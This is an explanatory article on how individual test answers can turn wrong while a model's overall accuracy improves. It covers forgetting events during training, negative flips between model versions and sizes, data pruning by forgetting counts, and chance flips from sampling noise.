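# Examples that get worse as models improve: forgetting during training and non-monotone behaviour across scale

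## How single answers can get worse while accuracy rises

A machine learning model can become more accurate overall and still get some examples wrong that it used to get right. An image classifier that labels 85 out of 100 photographs correctly may mislabel a few that its predecessor got right, even though the predecessor labelled only 80 correctly. The same thing happens within a single training run, and between small and large models in the same family. Researchers have studied it under names including example forgetting, update regression and backward incompatibility. Most of the evidence about individual examples comes from image classifiers, from language models about the size of BERT (a 2018 Google model with a few hundred million parameters) and from open language models of up to about 32 billion parameters.

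A table makes the matter easy to picture. Each row is an example, meaning one input with a reference answer. Each column is a model, or one model at some point in its training. A small invented case:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | right | right | right |
| Example B | wrong | right | right |
| Example C | right | wrong | wrong |
| Example D | wrong | right | right |
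| Example E | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Accuracy** | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Aggregate accuracy is the share of all examples in a set that a model answers correctly. Here it is the average of each column, and it climbs steadily even though example C goes from right to wrong and stays wrong. The averages would be identical if C had stayed right and A had gone wrong instead. Whether that matters depends on whether one right answer can make up for the loss of another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that for factual knowledge it cannot, because recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

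The columns can represent successive points in training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and engineers save copies called checkpoints along the way. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) repeatedly checked the same training examples during a run and counted a forgetting event whenever the network classified an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next.

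Another way to order the columns is by model size. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) fills in such a table for 19 models from four families, all of which take both images and text. Each model has 29,386 questions, which makes 558,334 cells in total. Models in a family share most of their design, but they may differ in training data or in how they process images as well as in size, so size need not be the cause when a row turns from right to wrong.

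Finally, the columns can be successive released versions of a product. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, two generations of open language models from Alibaba. The newer model was about 4 points more accurate on average across the paper's tasks. Yet on a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal, the older model chose the reference answer, the blue whale, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. Another question asked for the income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. The older model correctly answered 7,425 dollars. The newer one answered 2,925 dollars, which comes from counting the weekday classes once instead of five times.

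New versions often come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Every training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that retraining on the same data with only the seed changed makes some previously correct answers wrong, so some of the differences between any two columns are due to chance.

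### Four outcomes and one identity

Comparing an old or smaller model with a new or larger one sorts each test example (an "item") into one of four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only the old model is right (a negative flip), or only the new model is right (a positive flip). Churn is the share of items that flip in either direction.

Answers can also change on items that both models get wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on making language model updates compatible with their predecessors, points to items where the old model answers A, the new one answers B, and the correct answer is C. A user would notice this change, but it does not count as a flip.

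Write *a* for the old model's accuracy, *b* for the new model's, *n* for the share of negative flips and *p* for the share of positive flips. The old model's right answers consist of those the new model keeps plus those it loses, so *a* = kept + *n*. The new model's right answers consist of those it keeps plus those it gains, so *b* = kept + *p*. Subtracting one from the other removes the kept answers:

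*b* − *a* = *p* − *n*

The gain in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips. A gain of one point may mean that the new model fixed 1% of the items and broke none. It may also mean that the model fixed 6% and broke 5%, an example from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022).

Accuracy thus settles the difference between the two kinds of flip and leaves their size open, though only within limits. Negative flips all lie among the items the old model had right, so *n* cannot exceed *a*. They also lie among the items the new model has wrong, so *n* cannot exceed 1 − *b*. The ceiling is the smaller of the two, min(*a*, 1 − *b*), a result that Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021) prove in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*. As for the floor, it is zero whenever *b* is at least *a*, because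 the new model can then keep every old right answer and add others. (If accuracy falls, at least *a* − *b* of the items must have broken.)

The table shows three ways an update could raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, with figures as percentages of all items.

| | Nothing breaks | Independent errors | As much breaks as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 80 | 68 | 65 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 12 | 15 |
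| Wrong, then right | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Churn | 5 | 29 | 35 |

"Independent" means that the new model's error rate is 15% both on items the old model had right and on items it had wrong, so 0.80 × 0.15, or 12% of all items, break. All three columns show the same five-point improvement, which is consistent with any breakage between 0 and 15%.

Real pairs of models tend to be between the first and second columns, because models that learn from similar data tend to fail on the same items. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) includes a comparison in which the 50-layer image network ResNet-50 replaced the 18-layer ResNet-18. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.2%. Negative flips made up 4.9% of the images, so by the identity positive flips made up 9.3%. If the two models'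 errors had been independent, negative flips would have made up 18%. The observed rate was about 27% of that, but still larger than the net gain of 4.4 points.

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers with under 20 million parameters. It measures error overlap, which is the number of images that both the smallest and largest models misclassify, divided by the number that at least one of them misclassifies. The overlap would be 0.42 if the smallest model also made every error the largest made, and 0.21 if their errors were independent. The measured overlap was 0.35, which implies that the smallest model correctly classified roughly one in eight of the images the largest got wrong.

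The largest possible share of negative flips falls as models improve, since a model with 99% accuracy can get at most 1% of items newly wrong. But even a big improvement can cause some. Yan and colleagues report that replacing AlexNet, an early deep network for images, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused negative flips on 3% of ImageNet items. A developer can avoid negative flips entirely by copying the old model, but then accuracy doesn't improve. Because lowering the error rate and avoiding new errors are separate goals, a developer who wants both has to measure both.

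### Two denominators

Papers calculate the negative flip rate with different denominators. Yan and colleagues, who proposed the measure, divide negative flips by all items, and this is the usual definition. Sheng and Lu divide only by the items the old model got right, so their rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong after the update.

The second denominator was used earlier under another name. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines a compatibility score as the fraction of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, and Srivastava and colleagues adopted it as "backward trust compatibility". One minus that score is the rate as Sheng and Lu define it.

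Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 items from 80% to 85% but turns 40 right answers wrong. Those 40 are 4% of all items and 5% of the 800 that the old model got right. The gap between the two rates is wider when the old model is weaker. If it had got only 200 items right, the same 40 losses would still be 4% of all items but 20% of its right answers. The rate over all items equals the rate over old right answers multiplied by *a*, the old model's accuracy.

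*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested language models as judges of how relevant a passage is to a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on both collections of queries, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. Readers often have to infer from the wording whether such a figure is a share of the old model's right answers or of all cases. Read literally, this one is a share of the right answers. The older version was right about half the time, so the share of all cases would be nearer 3%.

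Cai and colleagues also measure negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. In the example above it would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. The ratio is most informative when accuracy hardly changes. When they replaced one sentence parser with another of a different design, the share of words assigned the correct grammatical head rose only from 91.76% to 91.81%. But 2.14% of all words had gone from right to wrong, and these made up about a quarter of the new parser's errors.

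### Neighbouring phenomena

Negative flips are easy to confuse with several better-known effects in which a model gets worse. In all of those effects an average gets worse, whereas single answers can become wrong while every reported average improves.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a whole earlier task. If a network learns to recognise handwritten digits and is then trained on letters alone, its accuracy on digits may collapse. Harmon and colleagues list a case from language models in which continual fine-tuning lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 10%. By contrast, in the updates that Cai and colleagues study, the task stays the same and the new model has full access to the earlier training data. Toneva and colleagues took the word "forgetting" from the literature on catastrophic forgetting, but they also applied it to examples of a single task, which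 the network keeps seeing throughout training.

A model overfits when it performs better on its training data than on new data. For example, a curve with as many adjustable coefficients as data points can pass through every noisy point and then miss the next one badly. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) describes the textbook pattern, in which a model's loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) keeps falling on the training data as its capacity grows, while its loss on test data falls to a minimum and then rises. Overfitting therefore worsens the average result on test data. It also does not explain forgetting events, which happen on the training examples themselves, where an overfitted model should do well.

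In double descent, average test error falls, rises and then falls again. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this happening as either model capacity or training time increases, with the peak near the interpolation threshold, where a model first fits all its training data without error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the pattern for a ResNet-18 and for a simple linear model. Overall accuracy is worse at the peak than just before the rise. Jeffares and van der Schaar note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, probably because ordinary training practices, such as stopping early, suppress it. Double descent is therefore unlikely to explain why larger language models fail on some items that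 smaller ones got right.

Inverse scaling, in which average performance on a task falls as models get larger, comes closest to this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of hindsight neglect, a test of whether a model can tell if a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's solved examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, but the question is about a bet whose odds and outcome disagree. Small models do about as well as guessing, while models trained with more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations do worse.

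The distinction from negative flips depends on how many questions one averages over. Saxena and colleagues apply the term to subtasks, which are single question categories within a benchmark and can decline while the benchmark as a whole improves. In one of their strongest cases, a set of 150 jigsaw questions, Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion parameters and 62% with 32 billion. The larger model missed 44 questions that the smaller one got right and got 11 right that the smaller one missed, so single answers changed in both directions even within a category that clearly got worse.

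## Training examples that a network learns and then forgets

The columns in a table of right and wrong answers can be as little as one training step apart. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random group of training examples, called a mini-batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run usually lasts many epochs. All examples share the same weights, so a step that reduces the error on the current mini-batch can change the answer to another example from right to wrong.

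Toneva and colleagues treated each mini-batch as a small task that the next one replaces, by analogy with catastrophic forgetting. They asked whether a network repeatedly forgets the same examples, and whether there are others it never forgets once it has learned them.

### How to count forgetting events

Let acc(*i*, *t*) be 1 if the network classifies training example *i* correctly after *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a drop from 1 to 0 between consecutive steps, and a learning event is a rise from 0 to 1. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some step and classifies it correctly at every step after that. An example is forgettable if it has at least one forgetting event.

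Labelling a prediction right or wrong doesn't show how close it was, so Toneva and colleagues also used the classification margin. A classifier gives each class a raw score and picks the highest-scoring class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the network is right and strongly negative when it is badly wrong.

Following the definition to the letter would mean running the whole training set through the network after every small update, which is far too slow. The algorithm checks an example only when it turns up in the current mini-batch, since the network has to process it then anyway. For every example it stores a count and the result of the last check, both starting at zero, and it goes through each mini-batch as follows:

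1. Note whether the network currently classifies the example correctly.
2. If it does not, but did at the previous check, add one to the example's count.
3. Store the new result in place of the old one.
4. After doing this for the whole mini-batch, update the weights.

Recording how many times each example is forgotten takes little storage. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), which uses this count as a baseline for choosing training data, puts the storage at about 5 megabytes for the more than one million images in ImageNet.

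Counting this way can miss forgetting events but can't overcount them. If the network gets an example right at one check and wrong at the next, its answer must have changed from right to wrong at least once in between, so each counted event reflects at least one real one. The count misses any case where the answer goes wrong and recovers between two checks.

Suppose an example's record over seven successive steps is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. It has three learning events (at steps 2, 5 and 7) and two forgetting events (at steps 4 and 6). If the example had come up only at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, its record would have been 0, 1, 1, 1. Its forgetting count would then be zero, and it would be wrongly classed as unforgettable.

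Some other records show what the definition does with awkward cases:

| Record | Forgetting events | Times wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | unforgettable |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 6 | unforgettable |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 7 | never learned |
| 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 2 | forgettable |
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 | forgettable |
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 3 | 4 | forgettable |

An example that the network never learns has no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues do not call it unforgettable. When they sort examples by number of forgetting events, they treat its count as infinite. They have no such rule for an example that the network learns only at the very end of training. It qualifies as unforgettable even though the network had little time to forget it, and this matters for finding wrong labels.

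An example that the network forgot once early in training and then relearned has the same count as one that it forgot only at the last step, although the finished network gets only the first one right. The count therefore doesn't show whether a model has got worse on an example.

The flickering record in the last row could come from an example on the boundary between two classes, where the top two scores are nearly equal and a tiny change in the weights flips the answer. High counts would be of little interest if most arose this way, so Toneva and colleagues averaged each example's margin over its forgetting events and compared the result with its count. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.74. Examples with the most forgetting events tended to be ones the network got wrong by a wide margin, so nearly equal scores alone cannot explain the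 high counts.

### How many examples, and whether they are the same ones

Toneva and colleagues trained networks with five seeds on each of three standard image datasets and counted the examples that were unforgettable in all five runs. In MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 55,012 were unforgettable (91.7%). Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of the same images in one fixed way, which makes the task harder for networks that rely on local shapes, and 45,181 were unforgettable (75.3%). In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, the count was 15,628 (31.3%). In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only a tenth as many images per class, 7.6% were unforgettable. Forgetting thus ranges from rare on easy data to close to universal on hard data, even though all of these networks reach good accuracy.

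The same examples tend to have high counts from run to run. On CIFAR-10, the counts from two seeds had an average Pearson correlation of 0.892. When Toneva and colleagues split ten runs into two groups of five and added up the counts in each group, the correlation between the groups was 0.976. If each count were a fixed tendency of the example plus independent noise, pooling five runs should give a correlation of 5 × 0.892 / (1 + 4 × 0.892), which is also 0.976. So a single run gives a good but noisy estimate of a stable tendency, and pooling five runs removes most of the noise.

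To test whether forgetting could be due to chance, they also copied the untrained network and trained the original as usual. At every step they shuffled the numbers in the original's update and applied the result to the copy, so that the copy's weights changed by realistic amounts but in random directions. Averaged over five seeds, the copy forgot no example more than twice, and most less than once. The agreement between seeds is stronger evidence than this control, because a network with random updates presumably never gets far above guessing and so has few correct answers to forget.

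That agreement is looser in fine-tuning. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two image networks of different design, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of birds. They checked every training image at the end of every epoch. With the training images held fixed and only the seed changed, the rank correlation between counts was 0.37 to 0.56. Their runs lasted about 17 to 50 epochs, against 200 for CIFAR-10 in the original study, so there were fewer events to count and chance had more weight. (An earlier version of their analysis had found almost no agreement. It had matched images by position in the training list, and the seed changed the list.)

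Which examples a network forgets depends on the network's design as well as on the data. Daga and Ramu fitted a forgetting rate to each image and compared the rates across runs. On the retinal scans, the agreement between two runs of the same network was 0.45 for ResNet-18 and 0.59 for DeiT-Small, but the agreement between a ResNet-18 run and a DeiT-Small run was only 0.30.

Within a single run, networks often forget training examples but rarely lose them for good. In their records, between 55% and 77% of the images had no forgetting event after the network first learned them. The network forgot nearly all the others at some point but later relearned them, and only 0.1% to 0.8% of images were forgotten and never relearned. Among images forgotten at least once, a currently wrong answer had a 47% to 70% chance of being right an epoch later.

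### What kind of examples have high counts

The unforgettable CIFAR-10 images are easy to recognise, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten include odd images, such as a truck on a brown background. Toneva and colleagues suspected that the most forgotten images share a poor fit with the rest of their class. To test this, they changed the labels of a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained again. The images forgotten most often were ones with changed labels, and none of the changed images was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the difference. Adding heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images had a similar effect.

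CIFAR-100 contains a natural version of the experiment. Its 36 most forgotten images all appear in the training set more than once, under different labels. One photograph, for example, is labelled "girl" in one copy and "baby" in another. A network can't predict both labels for the same image, so each time it learns one copy it is likely to forget the other.

In another experiment, Toneva and colleagues split 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at random into two halves and trained a network on one half at a time, switching every 20 epochs. Accuracy on the half not in use fell slightly, even though both halves came from the same source. They then repeated the experiment with 5,000 never-forgotten images in one half and 5,000 that had been forgotten at least once in the other. Training on the never-forgotten images reduced accuracy on the forgettable ones more than in the random split, whereas training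 on the forgettable images barely reduced accuracy on the never-forgotten ones. Training on harder images therefore seems to help the network retain easier ones, but not vice versa.

### Leaving out what the network never forgets

If training on the forgettable examples also preserves a network's performance on the others, the network may not need to train on the others. Toneva and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 images in order of how often they had been forgotten, starting with the least forgotten, and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. They could remove 30% of the images with accuracy comparable to that of the network trained on everything, which had a test error of 3.99%. Removing 35% lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed images at random. They could remove about 80% of MNIST and 50% of permuted MNIST, but in CIFAR-100 only about 8% of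 the images were unforgettable and could be safely removed. They could thus remove more of a dataset when more of its examples were unforgettable.

They also left out blocks of 5,000 images, one block at a time. Removing a block generally hurt performance more when its average forgetting count was higher, but the damage shrank again for the blocks with the highest counts. This suggests that some of the most forgotten images do more harm than good. An example may have a high count because it is informative or because its label is wrong, and the count alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

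Toneva and colleagues compare forgettable examples to support vectors. In a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, only the training points closest to the boundary between classes determine its position, so deleting the others doesn't move it. The comparison explains why so many examples are dispensable. It fits their margin measurements less well, because the most forgotten images were wrong by a large margin, while points near a boundary should be wrong by only a small one.

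The counts come from a training run on the full data, so removing examples saves time only in later runs. The first run can be shortened, because the ranking of CIFAR-10 images is reasonably good after 25 of the 200 epochs and very stable after 75. The ranking can also come from a smaller network. A larger network that took eight hours to train performed nearly as well without 30% of the images when they were chosen using a ranking from ResNet-18, which took two hours to train.

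### Scores that use more than right and wrong

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) also follows individual examples during training, but it records the probability that a language model gives to the correct label at the end of each epoch. The average over epochs is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability. The paper also defines correctness as the share of epochs in which the model's answer is right. Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions: easy-to-learn examples (high confidence, low variability), hard-to-learn examples (low confidence, low variability) and ambiguous examples (high variability).

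Variability captures changes that a forgetting count misses. If the probability of the correct answer to a two-way question swings between 0.55 and 0.95, the model always answers correctly, so there are no forgetting events. But averages and standard deviations ignore order. An example that the model gets wrong for five epochs and right for the next five can have the same confidence and variability as one that alternates throughout, though their forgetting counts differ.

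Swayamdipta and colleagues used each score to choose a third of the training data for WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that need common sense, and trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on it. A random third gave 73.3% accuracy, the third picked by forgetting counts 75.5% and the third with the highest variability 78.7%, against 79.7% for the full set. On a separately written test of the same skill, forgetting counts did slightly worse than random selection (84.8% against 85.6%), while high variability gave 87.6% and beat the full training set's 86.0%. But when they kept only the 17% or less of the data with the highest variability, training failed and the model did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of that small subset with easy examples fixed the problem, so a model still needs some easy examples, though it may not need any particular one.

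*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposes a score, EL2N, that does not require a long training run. It is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, measured early in training and averaged over several networks with different starting weights. If there are three classes, the first is correct and the network predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.37. A confident wrong prediction of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 scores about 1.16. Unlike a count of how often an example is forgotten, EL2N measures how wrong the network is, but it does not reflect anything that happens later in training.

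Paul and colleagues could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy by using scores from epoch 20, averaged over ten runs. But the highest-scoring examples were not the best ones to keep. When they kept only 40% of the images, the best subset left out roughly the 500 with the highest scores, and more than that when some labels had been randomised. Toneva and colleagues saw the same pattern among examples with the highest forgetting counts.

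Paul and colleagues also reported that a related score, the size of the update each example would cause, could identify important examples before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, reproduced the EL2N result at epoch 20 but found that this related score, computed on untrained networks, was no better than random selection. The original finding came from a bug in how a software library restored saved checkpoints, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

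Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measure how quickly a network forgets examples after it stops training on them. They divide the data into two halves, train a network on the first half until it gets every example right, and then train it on the second half only. The second-split forgetting time of an example from the first half is the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again. In their experiments, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and forgot rare ones, such as members of a small subgroup within a class, slowly. It tended not to forget examples that were complex but neither mislabelled nor rare.

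This happens because the second half contains many examples similar to an ordinary mislabelled one. If someone has labelled an ordinary cat "dog", training on the correctly labelled cats in the second half pulls the network's answer back to "cat". A rare example has few or no similar examples there, so the second round of training does little to change the network's answer. Forgetting counts from ordinary training don't distinguish these cases because the network keeps training on all of them. This method requires a second round of training, and the result depends on the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) in that round. If the rate is very low, the network can learn the second half without forgetting the first.

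### Do forgetting counts find wrong labels?

The 20% experiment suggests they do, but Maini and colleagues got a very different result. They changed 10% of the labels in several image collections and measured how well each score picked out the changed ones. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

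| Training set | Forgetting count | Share of epochs correct | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.912 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.900 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.899 | 0.865 |
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.990 | 0.987 |

On three of the five collections, the forgetting count did worse than guessing at identifying mislabelled examples, because they usually had fewer forgetting events than correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learns mislabelled examples so late that it has little time to forget them. Such an example has the record 0 0 0 0 0 0 1.

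In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to a related problem early in training. If an image obviously shows a cat but is labelled "dog", the network may predict "cat" at every check, so it never learns the given label and no forgetting event is recorded. They propose counting "wrong events", the epochs in which the prediction disagrees with the label. This count gives the same information as correctness in *Dataset Cartography*, which measures how often the prediction matches the label. The table's middle column also uses this information, and it does nearly as well as second-split forgetting without a second round of training.

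Toneva and colleagues' sorting rule would at first put the mislabelled cat at the top of the ranking, because it treats never-learned examples as forgotten infinitely often. Once the network memorises the wrong label, the image's forgetting count becomes zero and it drops to the bottom. The ranking therefore depends heavily on when training stops. Maini and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs and stopped sooner if the network had stayed at perfect training accuracy for five epochs. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200, which gives the network more time to forget a wrong label after first learning it. This probably explains much of the disagreement, though the studies also differ in network and learning-rate schedule. Counting how often the network is wrong is a safer way to find bad labels than counting how often it changes its answer.

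### Do they help to choose data?

Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested forgetting counts and EL2N while removing anywhere from none to nearly all of the training data. They used synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged each score over ten networks. With 40% of CIFAR-10 removed, pruning by either score gave about 2 points higher accuracy than random removal. The advantage was smaller on MNIST and the synthetic data. When very little data remained, random selection worked better than either score, and keeping the lowest-scoring examples worked better than keeping the highest-scoring ones. Easy examples are redundant only while similar ones remain in the training set.

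Wrong labels caused a much bigger failure. When Freese and Theunissen randomised 30% of the labels, removing low-count examples first made accuracy collapse, because the mislabelled examples had high counts and made up a growing share of the remaining data. Accuracy initially rose when they removed high-count examples first. Low-count examples therefore need to go first on clean data and high-count examples first on noisy data, but someone with an unfamiliar dataset may not know which kind it is.

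In large datasets, many examples can also tie with the same number of forgetting events. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports that about 110,000 images in one case had none. A subset of 10,000 had to be chosen from that group at random, which may explain why the method did poorly there.

Showing fragile examples more often, instead of removing the stable ones, has not helped either. Daga and Ramu used their fitted forgetting rates to set how often the network saw each image, making some images up to 28 times as likely to be drawn as others. They compared uniform sampling with this method and various others, and none of the 48 comparisons showed a reliable difference. With three seeds per method, they could only have detected effects of about four points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. They suggest that extra showings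 add little because the network usually relearns a forgotten image within an epoch or two anyway.

For larger language models the evidence is indirect. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on subsets of multiple-choice questions chosen by five difficulty scores, which included confidence and variability but not forgetting counts. Random subsets often worked as well or better. The difficult examples came from a narrow part of the data, and the less a subset resembled the full set, the lower the accuracy after training on it (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Paul and colleagues had already suspected that poor coverage was why their scores failed when they removed most of the data. Selecting by forgetting count also favours difficult examples, so it could well have the same weakness, but that remains untested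 in these models.

### Why the counts do not carry over to test answers

All of these counts come from examples that the network trains on repeatedly. When it gets one wrong, the next update that includes the example pushes the answer back towards the label. The network doesn't train on test questions, so if an update spoils the answer to one, only training on other examples can restore it, and only by chance. The high recovery rates that Daga and Ramu measured therefore may not apply to test questions.

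The counting method works on any labelled data. Benkert, Aribido and AlRegib (2022), in *Example Forgetting*, trained a network to label rock layers in seismic images and counted forgetting events for every pixel. For validation and test images, which the network did not train on, their procedure repeats the check after each epoch without updating the weights. Forgetting on test data has to be counted with checks like these. In CIFAR-10, 31.3% of training images are unforgettable, but we can't use that figure to estimate how many test images a network will keep getting right once it has got them right.

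## Chance flips and real changes

When a model's answer to a test item goes from right to wrong, the model may have got worse at that item, or it may have been lucky the first time or unlucky the second. A single pair of answers can't distinguish these cases. The model has got worse at the item only if its success probability on that item, *p*, has fallen. This is the share of attempts it would get right if it answered the item many times.

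Attempts differ because language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, favouring tokens with a high probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

### Flips between two runs of one model

If an unchanged model answers the same item twice, independently, and has probability *p* of being right each time, the chance of a negative flip (right, then wrong) is *p*(1 − *p*). A positive flip is equally likely. Each chance is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest, at 25%, when *p* is 0.5.

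Here is what this does to an invented benchmark:

| Share of items | *p* | Adds to accuracy | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **70%** | **5%** |

The model has not changed, but 5% of the items flip from right to wrong, which is 7% of those it first got right. Another 5% flip from wrong to right, so accuracy stays near 70%. At the same accuracy, chance could flip as many as 21% of the items in each direction, which would happen if every item had *p* = 0.7.

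If an item's success probability does change, from *p* to *q*, the chance of a negative flip is *p*(1 − *q*). An item that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 still has a 15% chance of going from right to wrong, and one that declines from 0.9 to 0.6 has a 54% chance of being right both times. Whether an item flips once is therefore only weak evidence about whether its success probability changed.

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over a benchmark also appears in work on error bars. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls it prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that on many benchmarks the items' success probabilities roughly follow a U-shaped beta distribution whose shape depends only on the model's accuracy *a*. Under that distribution, an average of *a*(1 − *a*)/2 of the items flip from right to wrong by chance, or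 10.5% at an accuracy of 70%. This is a rule of thumb for temperatures of about 0.7 to 1. Lower temperatures generally produce less prediction noise.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%, counting both directions) flipped between two runs of the same models on the same queries. With only two runs, flips caused by a temporary problem at the service hosting the models can't be distinguished from ordinary chance flips.

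Chance flips largely cancel out in the average score on a large benchmark, but not on a small one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when nine models were run 20 times on small mathematics tests. Independent sampling can produce a standard deviation of at most 9 points on a test of 30 questions, so the highest figures may be ranges rather than standard deviations.

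Greedy decoding removes most of this noise, though commercial models' answers can still vary at temperature zero. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, cite numerical rounding and unannounced updates among the causes. When a model is nearly undecided on an item, greedy decoding still gives a single answer, and a tiny change to the model can flip it.

### The guessing baseline

On multiple-choice tests, some of the noise comes from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to some items and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest, which make up a share *u* of the test. A guessed item has *p* = 1/*k*, so between two runs of the unchanged model, the share of all items that flip from right to wrong by luck is

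*u* × (1/*k*) × (1 − 1/*k*)

With four options and 40% of the items guessed, that is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 7.5%.

*u* can't be observed directly, but under these assumptions it can be calculated from the accuracy, *a*. The model gets all the known items right and one in *k* of the guessed ones, so *a* = (1 − *u*) + *u*/*k*. Solving for *u* and substituting it into the formula above gives (1 − *a*)/*k*, the error rate divided by the number of options. For a model with 70% accuracy on a four-option test, this is 30% / 4, again 7.5%.

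Harmon and colleagues use the same know-or-guess model to adjust their measure of forgetting, but they assume that lucky correct answers before training are independent of wrong answers afterwards across the whole test. In the example, this gives a baseline of only 3%. This correction is too small for an unchanged model, because it guesses on the same items both times.

The baseline depends on how models behave when they don't know the answer. A model that always picks option A when unsure will never flip. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two has *p* = 0.5 on that item, so it flips more often than a model that guesses among all four.

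### Noise from the training seed

Asking one checkpoint the same question repeatedly measures only that checkpoint's success probability. A training recipe could produce a model with *p* = 1 on some item for half of all seeds and *p* = 0 for the other half. Each model would then be always right or always wrong on that item, so repeated sampling would show no noise. But if two models were trained with different seeds, the first would get the item right and the second would get it wrong 25% of the time.

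More generally, let *m* be the average of *p* over all seeds. The chance that one trained model gets the item right and another gets it wrong is *m*(1 − *m*), which splits into two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across seeds

Repeated sampling from one checkpoint estimates only the first part, and only for that checkpoint. Estimating the second requires several training runs.

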